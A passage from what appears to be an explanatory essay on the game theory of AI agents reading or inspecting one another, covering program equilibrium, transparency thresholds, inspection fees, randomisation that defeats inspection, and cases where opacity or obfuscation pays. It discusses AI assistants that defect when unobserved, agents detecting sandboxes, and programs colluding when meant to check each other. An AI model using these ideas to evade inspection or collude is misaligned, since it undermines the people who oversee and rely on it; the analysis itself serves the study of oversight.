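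2. Let *x* be player 1's best response to *a*₂ in the base game. Because player 1 has undetectable deviations, there is a program ρ that looks the same as π₁ to player 2's program and plays *x* when it receives μ.
3. If player 1 switches to ρ, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still plays *a*₂. Player 1 now gets the payoff from playing *x* against *a*₂.
4. The original pair was an equilibrium, so this payoff can't be higher than the one from *a*₁. Since *x* is a best response, *a*₁ must be one too.
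5. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so *a*₁ and *a*₂ form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game is still an equilibrium outcome, as it is when programs are fully readable, because each owner can submit a program that plays its equilibrium action whatever information it receives.

Steps 1 to 4 use only player 1's undetectable deviations, so one evasive player can be enough to prevent cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that player must defect in any pure program equilibrium, and the other player then does best to submit DefectBot. In the trust game, only Alice's ability to read the assistant matters. If Bobble has undetectable deviations, its assistant will defect if trusted, so Alice walks out. If instead Alice is opaque and the assistant is fully readable, she can submit a program that trusts only an assistant that will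 cooperate, and Bobble's best reply is to supply one.

The theorem puts no limit on how much an owner discloses, but a disclosure creates commitment only if it rules out some behaviour. Bobble could publish the assistant's size, its training data and its answers to ten thousand test questions, and still commit to nothing if, for every assistant that fits this description, another fits it equally well and steals the money. CliqueBot needs only one bit of information about its opponent, which is whether the opponent's text matches its own. That bit is enough because an owner who switches to a defecting program also changes the bit. Duclaux and colleagues compare this requirement to Bengt Holmström's principle in the economics of contracts that an additional signal can improve a contract only if it adds information about what the agent did.

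A player can deviate to any move undetected only if each group of programs that look the same to its peer contains at least one program for each move. With eight programs and two moves, each group needs at least two programs, so the peer's beliefs can divide the eight into at most four groups.

A player without undetectable deviations does not necessarily have a useful commitment. The definition covers every program and every belief, so a single exception is enough for a player to lack undetectable deviations. The theorem also does not cover how a program should treat inconclusive evidence of cooperation.

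### An experiment with blurred information

To study such cases, Duclaux and colleagues blurred the information that each of the eight programs from their earlier experiment received. Each program now works out which candidates in its belief it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called *caution*. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it is at least 80% sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. Even DupocBot can now lose to a defector, because its proofs cover the candidates and the actual opponent may be a different one.

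The beliefs come from a measure of distance between programs. A candidate's probability falls exponentially with its distance from the program that the opponent really submitted, so close relatives of that program are the hardest to rule out. There are two kinds of signal:

- *Behavioural* signals count the opponents, out of eight, against which two programs make different moves.
- *Syntactic* signals count the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's source code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

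Duclaux and colleagues put both on one scale by defining *transparency* as the average share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, computed all the equilibria at each step, and simulated populations in which successful programs spread.

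With behavioural signals, a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium is mutual defection. At a transparency of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The change is abrupt because a program switches moves only when its total crosses the caution level. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

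| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. At a caution of 1 they need full transparency, because with any blur the peer could still be any of the eight programs. Only CooperateBot would cooperate with all eight, so every other program then defects.

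The two columns also show that cooperation depends on the kind of information as well as the amount. Syntactic signals support cooperation at lower transparency than behavioural ones when caution is 0.7 or less, but require higher transparency when caution is 0.8 or 0.9. Two signals that remove the same amount of uncertainty can leave a program unsure about different opponents, and only some of that remaining uncertainty affects its move.

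Above the threshold, all simulated populations ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, they ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals. In those ranges the populations kept cycling, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of meetings. If the programs were supposed to check each other's work, this cooperation would be collusion.

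### What eight programs can show

The experiment is good evidence that cooperation doesn't require full transparency, at least in principle. But we can infer very little from its numbers about how much transparency real agents would need.

The thresholds come largely from the way the programs use their beliefs. Whenever transparency is above zero, the eight programs produce eight different beliefs, so neither player has undetectable deviations. A program that knew how the signals worked could identify its opponent from the exact belief. It could then cooperate only with its own copy, as CliqueBot does, at any transparency above zero. The threshold rule instead treats the belief as ordinary uncertainty, which is sensible when evidence is noisy. The table therefore shows how much information these particular programs need, and others might need less.

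The closed library creates the opposite problem, because all eight programs are known in advance and none was written to imitate another. In the real world, an owner could change one word of DupocBot so that it defects whatever its proof search finds. The new program would have almost the same syntax as DupocBot but would never cooperate. With enough such imitators, a syntactic signal that works well among the eight programs could become useless. Behavioural signals have a similar weakness if an imitator behaves well against every opponent used to measure it.

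Even within the library, more transparency doesn't always help. The thresholds depend on assuming one answer for the two unsettled pairings. Under the opposite answer, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether, as a general rule, more informative signals support more cooperation. They also note that their programs are far from large neural networks.

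### Seeing only how similar the other agent is

Two agents may know little about each other except that they run on the same family of models. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues study an idealised form of this situation in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). In their games, each program observes a single number measuring how much it differs from its opponent, and bases its move, which may be randomised, on that number.

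One number can be enough for the same reason that one bit is enough for CliqueBot. Suppose both owners submit a program that cooperates if the measured difference is small. Because of noise, two such programs pass each other's test with probability *s*, and a program that always defects passes with probability *m*. With the payoffs used so far, an owner expects 2*s* from staying with the cooperative program and 3*m* from switching to the defector. Staying is at least as good as switching if *s*/*m* is at least 1.5, which is also the limit of Gauthier's condition when almost everyone is a constrained maximiser.

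A similarity score can tolerate small differences in wording that would make CliqueBot defect, but it helps only when the players should make the same move. Knowing that Bobble's assistant resembles her doesn't help Alice, because she has no opportunity to steal from it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* leaves open how agents would observe their similarity in practice. It conjectures that agents could also cooperate if they could tell that similar learning procedures produced their behaviour.

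Translucency has a second meaning in game theory, which concerns what a player thinks would happen if it switched strategies. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop the usual assumption that a player can switch without affecting anyone else's choice. Their players may believe that if they switched, the other player would switch too. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) places this idea between two extremes, one where players decide independently and one where they always anticipate each other's decisions correctly. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use it to explain why people often cooperate in experiments where defection would earn them more, since a player who decides to defect may fear that the other will sense their guilt.

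Suppose a player intends to cooperate but considers defecting. She believes the other player would notice with probability α and defect too. If she is sure he will cooperate unless he notices, she gets 2 by cooperating and expects 3(1 − α) by defecting, so she cooperates if α is at least 1/3. If she gives only a probability β to his intending to cooperate, she cooperates if αβ is at least 1/3. Both probabilities are her beliefs, which may be wrong. An owner that knows its deviations are undetectable will set α to zero, while one that wrongly fears detection may cooperate until it learns that its deviations are undetectable.

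Halpern and Pass still assume that players are rational. They describe which strategies are possible when every player is rational, believes the others would remain rational even if that player switched strategies, believes that the others believe this too, and so on.

Similarity can also influence an agent when its peer cannot notice a switch. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports a kind of reasoning in language models and develops an equilibrium concept to capture it. An agent that considers deviating treats this as evidence that similar agents are likely to deviate in the same way. The number *b* measures the strength of this effect. At *b* = 0, the concept is the same as Nash equilibrium. At *b* = 1, the agents are exact copies, and each must play the strategy that is best for everyone when everyone plays it. Full cooperation becomes the only equilibrium once *b* exceeds 1/2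 in one of the paper's examples and 2/3 in another.

If *b* is simply the chance that the other player makes the same switch, the critical value in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here is 1/3. Above that value, a player who defects against a cooperator expects 3(1 − *b*), which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Unlike readable source code, a *b* above 1/3 also makes mutual defection unstable, because a player who switches to cooperation expects 2*b* − (1 − *b*) = 3*b* − 1, which is more than the 0 from mutual defection.

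Philosophers have long disagreed, and still do, about whether the reasoning is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a player whose accomplice is her exact replica, so the two are bound to make the same choice. One side argues that she should cooperate, because the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. The other side replies that her choice does not cause the replica's choice, and that defection leaves her better off whatever the replica does.

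If an agent's peer reads its internals before acting, replacing the agent's program can causally affect what the peer does, so the agent doesn't need to decide whether to accept non-causal arguments. Two agents that know only that they come from the same model family have no such causal link. If one defects, the other won't find out in time to respond, so a player who accepts only causal arguments will defect even against its own copy.

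## When inspection costs the peer something

An agent's internals can influence a peer only if the peer reads them, and reading takes effort. Program equilibrium leaves out this effort because the shared machine automatically gives each program the other's text. A peer that must make the effort will be tempted not to read, and an agent that expects nobody to read its internals has little reason to behave well.

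Kovařík and colleagues analyse this problem with *simulation games*. For a fixed cost, one player can learn exactly what the other will do and then choose its best response. The other player can't inspect anything and doesn't know whether the first has done so. "Inspection" here covers both running the agent in a sandbox and studying its code, because the theory treats them alike.

### The trust game with a fee

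In the trust game, Alice walks out because Bobble's AI assistant is too likely to steal her savings. Suppose Bobble now shares part of the assistant's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox. If the assistant turns out to be a defector, she walks out and has lost only the fee. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
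|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | -100, 150 |
| Alice inspects | 18, 25 | -7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

It would be convenient if Alice always inspected and Bobble always supplied an honest assistant, but this isn't stable. If the assistant is certain to cooperate, Alice saves 7 by trusting it blindly. If she is certain to trust it blindly, Bobble earns 150 instead of 25 by defecting. In any equilibrium with inspection, both sides therefore randomise, and each does so at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. (A player who strictly preferred one option would simply choose it.)

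Let *p* be the probability that Bobble supplies a defecting assistant. Alice expects:

- 25 − 125*p* if she trusts blindly
- 25(1 − *p*) − 7 = 18 − 25*p* if she inspects.

These are equal when 100*p* = 7, so the assistant defects 7% of the time.

Let *b* be the probability that Alice trusts blindly rather than inspects. A cooperating assistant earns Bobble 25 in either case. A defecting assistant earns Bobble 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she inspects, for an average of 150*b*. The two average payoffs are equal when *b* is 1/6, so Alice inspects with probability 5/6.

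Alice's expected payoff is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25 and Bobble's is 25, whereas both got nothing without inspection. Their combined payoff is 8.75 less than the 50 they would earn under full cooperation. Inspection fees account for about 5.8 of the shortfall, and the other 2.9 is profit they miss when an inspection exposes a defector and Alice leaves. She also loses her savings in a little over 1% of dealings, when she trusts the assistant without inspecting it and it is a defector.

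The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out, still exists. If she is sure that the assistant will defect, she has no reason to give up 7 to learn what she already believes. Bobble gains nothing by switching to an honest assistant, because Alice isn't looking. She doesn't have to be certain, since inspection isn't worth 7 to her if 25(1 − *p*) is at most 7, meaning she puts the chance of defection, *p*, at 72% or more. As with programs that read each other, inspection makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

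### What a lower fee changes

The following results are simple arithmetic from the payoffs in the table, with a general fee *c* in place of 7. In the equilibrium with inspection,

- the assistant defects with probability *c*/100
- Alice inspects with probability 5/6
- Alice earns 25 − 1.25*c*
- Bobble earns 25.

This holds for any fee between 0 and 20. The last column of the table shows the probability Alice must assign to defection for walking out to remain an equilibrium.

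| Fee | Assistant defects | Alice inspects | Alice earns | Bobble earns | Alice may walk out if defection is at least this likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 | 96% |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 | 72% |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 | 40% |
| above 20 | no deal | never | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The limit is 20 because an inspection is never worth more than that to Alice. It is worth most when trusting and walking out look equally good to her, which happens when the assistant defects one time in five. Without an inspection, she then expects to earn nothing. With one, she earns 25 four times out of five, or 20 on average. She won't pay a fee above 20, whatever she believes about the assistant.

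Alice inspects no more often when the inspection fee falls, because her inspection rate is the one that keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble doesn't pay the fee. The fee instead affects how often Bobble defects. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, except at a finite number of breakpoints, a change in the fee can leave the inspecting player's strategy unchanged while the inspected player's strategy changes in proportion.

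Bobble must therefore bring the fee below 20 to get any business, but in this equilibrium only Alice benefits if it goes lower. More obscure code lets Bobble defect more often, but as long as the fee is below 20, Alice's inspections hold Bobble's average payoff at 25. So if clearer code costs Bobble anything to write, it will stop just below 20, and Alice will keep almost none of the profit.

This reasoning assumes that Bobble knows what a reading costs Alice and that she has no other offers. Peers differ in how well they read, so a design that costs the better readers 15 might cost others 30, and Bobble would lose those customers. Competition also pushes the fee down. A rival whose assistant costs 1 to inspect would leave Alice with 23.75, so she would have no reason to accept 6.25 from Bobble. A higher fee also raises the risk of ending up in the wrong equilibrium. At a fee of 15, Alice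 can reasonably stay away if she thinks defection is 40% likely, but at a fee of 1 she would have to think it 96% likely. An owner with a poor reputation might pay for clearer code for this reason alone.

Kovařík and colleagues extend this positive result to generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the base game if the inspected player could publicly commit to one action. If inspection reduces the inspector's payoff by little enough, there is an equilibrium in which both players gain from it. Inspection doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who will defect in any case has no reason to predict the other's move. In some other games, inspection harms one side or both.

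The model also makes inspection more powerful than it is likely to be in practice. Whoever pays the fee gets a perfect forecast, and the assistant either can't tell that it is in a sandbox or can't act on the knowledge. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to arrange as agents grow more capable. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had yet to study simulation with strategic agents in the real world. The percentages above help show the direction of the incentives, but they are not estimates.

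### Fines and repeated dealings

Punishing defection can leave the remaining 7% defection rate unchanged. Suppose a contract makes Bobble pay a fine of 100 to a third party whenever an inspection exposes a defecting assistant. Defection is now as profitable as cooperation only if Alice trusts blindly half the time, since 150/2 − 100/2 = 25. She therefore inspects half the time instead of five times out of six. The defection rate stays the same because it depends only on Alice's payoffs, which the fine doesn't change.

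*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a game between an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that may check its work. A larger penalty for the solver makes audits rarer, while the chance that the solver behaves properly depends only on the auditor's payoffs. The literature on inspection games calls this the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments that the paper cites, inspectors did inspect less when punishments were higher, but offenders reacted to the punishments more than the theory predicts. A fine might therefore reduce defection, although the equilibrium does not predict this.

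Alice may also deal with the same assistant many times. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) notes that monitoring AI agents can take a lot of resources if it means simulating their source code, and it treats trust as a decision to monitor less. In its model of repeated games, agents can give up some of their payoff to check what their partners did. Strategies that no longer check every round once they have built up trust evolve in a wide range of social dilemmas. They promote cooperation where the temptation to defect is strong or where agents sometimes act in error.

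That could greatly reduce the burden of inspection over a long relationship. But these strategies check only past actions, so Alice would still have reason to take on a proper inspection when the stakes rise.

### An agent that can randomise unpredictably

Bobble picks an honest or a dishonest assistant at random before Alice inspects it, so she can find out which one she has. An agent with its own source of random numbers could instead wait until it acts to decide whether to be honest. Alice could then read the whole program and learn only the odds that it will be honest.

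*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difference between predicting an agent's random choices and knowing only their probabilities. Suppose a robot chooses each move with probability 1/3. An inspector who can predict its random numbers wins every time, while an inspector who learns only the probabilities gains nothing. But if the robot's owner instead picks at random among a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, either inspector wins every time.

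Their trust game has slightly different payoffs from Bobble's. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will act for him. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, each side gains $20,000. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and Bob gains it. If she walks out, both get nothing. An inspection costs her $2,000.

If the inspection revealed the robot's exact move, the earlier calculation would apply. Bob would supply a defecting robot 2% of the time, and the expected payoffs would be 17.6 for Alice and 20 for Bob. When the inspection reveals only the probability *q* that the robot will cooperate, it stops working:

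1. If Alice trusts the robot, she expects 20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 120*q* − 100. This is positive only if *q* is above 100/120, or 83.3%.
2. Suppose Bob plans to supply a robot that always cooperates, which earns him 20 if Alice trusts it. If he lowers *q* to 99%, an Alice who inspects it still expects 18.8 from trusting, so she still trusts. Bob's expected payoff rises to 20.8.
3. Bob can keep going. At 102/120, or 85%, Alice's gain from trusting only just covers the fee. But she has already spent the fee when she decides whether to trust, so it no longer affects her choice. Bob can go down to 83.3%, where he expects 33.3. (The model assumes that Alice trusts when she is indifferent. Otherwise, Bob would stop slightly above this point.)
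4. Whatever Alice does, Bob never does worse with the 83.3% robot than with a more cooperative one, and he does better whenever she trusts.
5. Alice can work this out in advance. The best robot she can expect to find gives her nothing if she trusts it, and she would walk out on any worse one. An inspection therefore costs her 2 and earns her nothing, so she doesn't inspect.
6. Without inspections, Bob does best with a robot that always defects, and Alice walks out.

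A cheaper inspection wouldn't help. Even at a fee of one dollar, Bob leaves Alice with no profit from which to pay it.

Bob's random number generator therefore prevents Alice from predicting what his robot will do, even though she can read all of its code. Bob earns nothing with the generator, but he would earn 20 if his robots couldn't randomise and Alice knew this. An owner in his position would gain by removing the generator, provided that peers could confirm the removal cheaply.

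Alice could also solve the problem herself if she could commit to rejecting any robot that cooperates less than 99% of the time. Bob would then do best to supply a 99% robot whenever he expected an inspection. The model rules this out because it assumes that Alice does whatever is best for her at that moment, given what she finds, and trusting an 84% robot is better for her than walking out. In their 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply. If Alice were herself a readable program, her code could include such a rule, as DupocBot's does.

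The failure extends beyond these payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the inspected agent sees its peer's move before choosing its own, this kind of inspection can't produce an equilibrium that is better for both sides, assuming the agent never picks a response when another would be better for both. Such an agent can treat its peer as badly as possible after every move except the one it wants the peer to make. After that move, it needs to leave the peer only what the peer could have secured anyway. The result covers the plain trust game, because the robot chooses only after Alice has trusted it.

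### How partial trust restores inspection

Inspection becomes useful again if Alice has an option between fully trusting and walking away. In the 2024 paper's example, she can secretly register her business in a jurisdiction with higher taxes but safer banks. This reduces the possible theft by much more than it reduces the profit.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | -100, 100 |
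| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | -25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice now prefers full trust to partial trust only if 20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) is greater than 10*q* − 25(1 − *q*). This simplifies to *q* > 75/85, or 88.2%. Below that she chooses partial trust, unless *q* is below 25/35, or 71.4%, in which case she walks out.

Bob can still replace a fully cooperative robot with a slightly less cooperative one, but he now has a reason to stop at 88.2%. If he goes any lower and Alice inspects the robot, she will switch to partial trust, and his expected payoff will drop from 29.4 to 11.8. More frequent theft can't make up the loss, because 14.3 is the most he can expect under partial trust from a robot she would still accept. With the 88.2% robot, Alice expects 5.9 from either kind of trust, which is enough to pay for an inspection.

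Bob is still tempted to supply a robot that always defects, in case she doesn't look. In equilibrium, he occasionally does. Kovařík and colleagues describe the form of this equilibrium, and the exact numbers follow from their payoffs by arithmetic:

- Bob supplies the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. An inspection saves Alice 25 whenever it exposes the defector, so at 8% it is worth exactly the fee of 2.
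- Alice inspects with probability 9/29, or 31%, and otherwise chooses partial trust without looking. After an inspection, she fully trusts the 88.2% robot and walks out on the other.
- The defecting robot earns Bob 25 when Alice doesn't inspect and nothing when she does. The 88.2% robot earns him 11.8 and 29.4 in the same two cases. At Alice's inspection rate, both average 17.2.

Alice's expected payoff is 3.4 after inspection fees. The equilibrium exists only if the fee is below about 4.8. The inspected side earns the same at any fee below that limit, as in Bobble's case.

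The next table compares the best equilibrium in each version of the game, at a fee of 2. Alice's expected payoff comes first.

| | Inspection reveals the exact move | Inspection reveals only the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust or walk out | 17.6, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Partial trust also available | 17.6, 20 | 3.4, 17.2 |

Partial trust recovers most of what Bob loses from unpredictable randomisation but only a small part of what Alice loses. Alice recovers less because Bob can still lower the robot's cooperation rate until she barely benefits from trusting it fully.

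Partial trust helps Alice only if it offers her a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here the ratios are 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. If partial trust halved all the stakes instead, she would risk 50 to gain 10, and it would stop being worthwhile at 83.3%, just as full trust does. Bob could then push her profit down to zero as before. Bob must also value full trust enough to not want to lose it.

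Finally, the robot must be unable to tell whether it has received full or partial trust. Otherwise it could cooperate at a different rate under each, and the negative result would apply again. Alice therefore benefits from hiding her precautions while she reads Bob's robot.

Kovařík and colleagues find a similar benefit where the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. In their example, Alice and Bob must independently pick the same one of two ventures before they reach a trust game. If they do, Alice is sure of 9 or 10 even if she then walks out, compared with 1 for staying out from the start. Inspection can be worth paying for because Alice can learn which venture Bob's robot will choose and secure that minimum. For games in general, however, they prove that deciding whether this kind of inspection adds an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard, meaning that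 no known method can do it efficiently for every large game.

### Paying a peer to look

In both papers, the cost of inspection is fixed and neither player controls it. According to the 2024 paper, though, Bob might be able to influence it in practice. If his interests are wholly opposed to Alice's, he may withhold details of the robot or obfuscate its design. If he wants her trust, he may make the robot easier to understand or subsidise the inspection.

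The 2023 paper shows that the peer always inspects if inspection costs less than nothing, which a large enough subsidy could in theory achieve. In Bobble's game, the assistant would then always cooperate, and the equilibrium in which Alice walks out would disappear. But Kovařík and colleagues doubt that an owner could bring the cost down even to zero. However simple the robot is and however much Bob pays, Alice will be tempted to skimp on her analysis, either to save effort or to keep some of the money.

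Suppose that in the trust game, Bobble pays Alice 7 for inspecting the assistant but can't tell whether she really does. Because she keeps the money even if she skips the inspection and trusts blindly, a careful inspection still costs her 7 more than a sham one. The assistant therefore still defects 7% of the time and Alice still inspects with probability 5/6, so the subsidy only transfers 7 from Bobble to her.

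An owner who wants a careful reader should therefore spend the money on making careful reading easier, for instance with simpler code or better analysis tools. These reduce the extra effort a real inspection takes compared with a sham one, and that difference determines how often the assistant defects.

The alternative is to check the inspector. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites a result by Rahman that an employer can keep a monitor honest by occasionally inducing violations to test whether the monitor reports them. Bobble could likewise plant a flaw in some of the code it sends out for inspection and pay only the customers who find it.

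## When opacity pays, and when a peer gains by not looking

Bobble wants Alice to read its assistant because it gets no business otherwise. But some agents lose by being read, some peers lose by being able to read, and sometimes reading ruins a deal for both sides. In the games below, the *reader* can inspect the other player's choice before making its own, and each table lists the reader's payoff first.

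### Pure conflict

In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a robot loses every round if its opponent can read its next move. A guessing game from Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 paper shows how much it can be worth to read an opponent's move. Suppose a defending agent hides a key on one of ten servers, and an attacking agent can search one of them. If the attacker finds the key, it wins 1 point from the defender. Otherwise, the defender wins 1 point from the attacker.

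A defender that picks a server at random keeps its key nine times out of ten, so it earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If the attacker can read which server the defender picked, it finds the key every time and the defender loses 1. Reading the choice lowers the defender's average payoff by 1.8 and raises the attacker's by 1.8 minus the inspection fee, so the attacker will pay any fee below 1.8.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every zero-sum game, whatever the fee for inspecting, the option to inspect never leaves the reader worse off or the player being read better off. The reader can always ignore the option and play as before. If it does inspect, its best reply is also the worst one for the other player, because their interests are exactly opposed.

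The defender can earn 0.8 again without hiding its whole program if it draws the server from an unpredictable random source after the attacker's inspection. The attacker then learns only that each server has a one in ten chance of being drawn. In the trust game, Bob lost all his business because he used the same kind of random source. An agent should therefore keep its random source when peers would use their predictions to beat it, but give it up when they need to predict its actions in order to trust it.

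### Legibility as a weapon

An agent can also use its own legibility to take something from a peer that reads it, as in the *commitment game* of Kovařík and colleagues. They give only the payoffs, which fit the following story.

Agent A publishes data on a fast or a slow server. Agent B, the reader, needs the data and must run on the same server to use it. Using the data earns B 2 on the fast server and 1 on the slow one. A doesn't care whether B gets the data. A saves 1 by publishing on the fast server, and gains 2 if B stays off that server, where A has other work to do.

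| | A publishes on the fast server | A publishes on the slow server |
|---|---|---|
| B runs on the slow server | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| B runs on the fast server | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B can't read A, A publishes on the fast server, because its payoff is 1 higher there wherever B runs. B knows this and runs there too. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives B a payoff of 2 and A a payoff of 1.

Now suppose that B always reads A's choice first. B will follow the data to either server, so A gets 1 by publishing on the fast server and 2 by publishing on the slow one. A therefore publishes on the slow server, and B follows and gets 1. B has more information than before but earns half as much.

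Before the reading, A could have announced that it would use the slow server, but B would not have believed it, since A would still have preferred the fast one. The reading makes the announcement credible. A gains from this for the same reason that Bobble does, but Bobble's commitment also benefits Alice, whereas A's leaves B worse off.

The result depends on what reading costs B. If someone pays B to read, it always reads, so the outcome that favours B is no longer an equilibrium. If reading is free, both outcomes are equilibria, and B can still run on the fast server without looking while A publishes there. But this equilibrium is fragile, because B does better to look if there is any chance that A will publish on the slow server by mistake.

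With a small fee *c* for reading A, there is an equilibrium in which B reads half the time and otherwise runs on the slow server without looking. A publishes on the slow server with probability 1 − *c*/2. B then earns 1 − *c*/2 and A earns 2. This equilibrium exists only if the fee is at most 2/3. B would therefore benefit from being visibly so bad at reading A that its fee exceeded 2/3.

### Refusing to look

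Schelling's house buyer has the same weakness as agent A. His bet helps him only if the seller learns of it. If the seller can't be reached until the sale closes, and the buyer knows this, the seller has nothing to fear from the bet. Likewise, a threat can't change what its target does if the target never receives it.

Bargaining over a fixed sum shows more directly how a player can gain by not looking. Suppose two players divide $10. The first demands a share, then the second does. If the demands add up to no more than $10, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. If the second player sees a demand for $9, its best reply is to ask for $1, so the first player can safely demand $9. But if the first player knows that the second won't see its demand, the first can no longer force the second to settle for the remainder. An even split becomes an equilibrium, though not the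 only one.

*Do people make strategic commitments?* reports an experiment with this kind of game, in which the second player could commit not to see the first player's demand. Subjects learned to avoid the information, but it took them considerable time. People evidently find it hard to see that information can hurt them, even in a game this simple, and an agent's designer may make the same mistake.

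The refusal must also be visible. If the first player can't tell whether the second has looked, the second has a strong reason to look, and the first will expect it to. A peer that can freely read an agent will find it hard to convince the agent that it won't. It will be more convincing if it never accepts access, or if its own code is readable and contains no step that inspects the agent.

### Deals that need a secret

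In the commitment game, the player being read gains what the reader loses. But reading can also hurt both players. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice proposes a joint project to Bob that would earn each of them 100. If he accepts, he puts his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Alice can then leave the account alone or guess the password once. If she guesses correctly, she gets 200 and Bob gets −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail and gets −999, while Bob gets 123 because he enjoys her punishment.

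There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so if Bob picks his at random, Alice has no reason to guess. Bob can safely accept the project, and both get 100. If Alice can pay less than 100 to find out which password Bob will choose, she will do so and take his money. Bob foresees this and turns the project down. Both would be better off if inspection were too expensive for Alice.

Alice lost Bob's trust only because she gained the ability to read him. She might prefer to promise not to look, but once Bob has accepted, she earns more by looking.

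Bob may be able to show Alice his decision rule while keeping his password secret. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) show that this can work if Alice learns only the probability of each action Bob's robot might take. She then knows that the robot will choose a password at random, which doesn't help her guess it. They prove that in some games this weaker inspection allows an equilibrium that is better for both players, while an inspection that reveals exact choices does not.

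The proof adds a password to the lending game with partial trust. If Alice can read exact choices, Bob opts out at least 90% of the time, for any fee below 0.1, and both end up worse off than if she had walked out. If she can read only probabilities, the password stays safe and the equilibrium with partial trust survives. An agent that wants to be trusted should therefore keep keys and passwords out of whatever it shows its peers, and generate them only after the inspection.

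### A fee that is neither too low nor too high

Sometimes inspecting a peer both protects an agent from exploitation and gives it an incentive to exploit the peer. In a third example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice and Bob can each leave with a payoff of zero. If both stay, Bob secretly chooses between the joint project and an unfair guessing game, in which Alice almost certainly loses 150 to Bob unless she has read his number. If she has read it, she wins 150 from him.

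Without inspection, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out. With free inspection, Alice would win the guessing game and steal the proceeds of the project, so Bob walks out. But if an inspection costs 101, Alice would pay for it in the guessing game, where it improves her result by 300, but not in the project, where stealing earns her only 100 more than cooperating.

Let *g* be the probability that Bob chooses the guessing game. An inspection gains Alice 300*g* + 100(1 − *g*), which equals the fee when *g* = (*c* − 100)/200. At a fee of 101, Bob chooses the guessing game once in 200 times and the project otherwise. Alice inspects 5 times in 19, which makes both choices equally good for Bob, and trusts him blindly the rest of the time. Her expected payoff is 98.75 and his is about 71. (The paper prints 1/400 for Bob's probability, but its payoffs give 1/200. It also rounds the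 harm to a betrayed Bob to zero, which makes Alice's inspection rate 1/4 and Bob's payoff 75.)

| Inspection fee | What happens | Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | Alice would always inspect, so Bob walks out | 0, 0 |
| 101 | Mostly cooperation | 98.75, 71 |
| 140 | Bob chooses the guessing game 20% of the time | 50, 71 |
| Above 180 | Inspection costs too much, so Alice walks out | 0, 0 |

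Alice benefited from a lower inspection fee throughout the range of fees at which she dealt with Bobble. In this case, however, lowering the fee from 101 to 99 ends the deal. Better analysis tools can therefore destroy cooperation between agents that relied on inspection being expensive.

### What else a reader learns

An inspection meant to answer one question usually reveals other things too. Kovařík and colleagues mention privacy and trade secrets as reasons an agent's owner might not allow inspection. Small examples are enough to work out three kinds of exposure.

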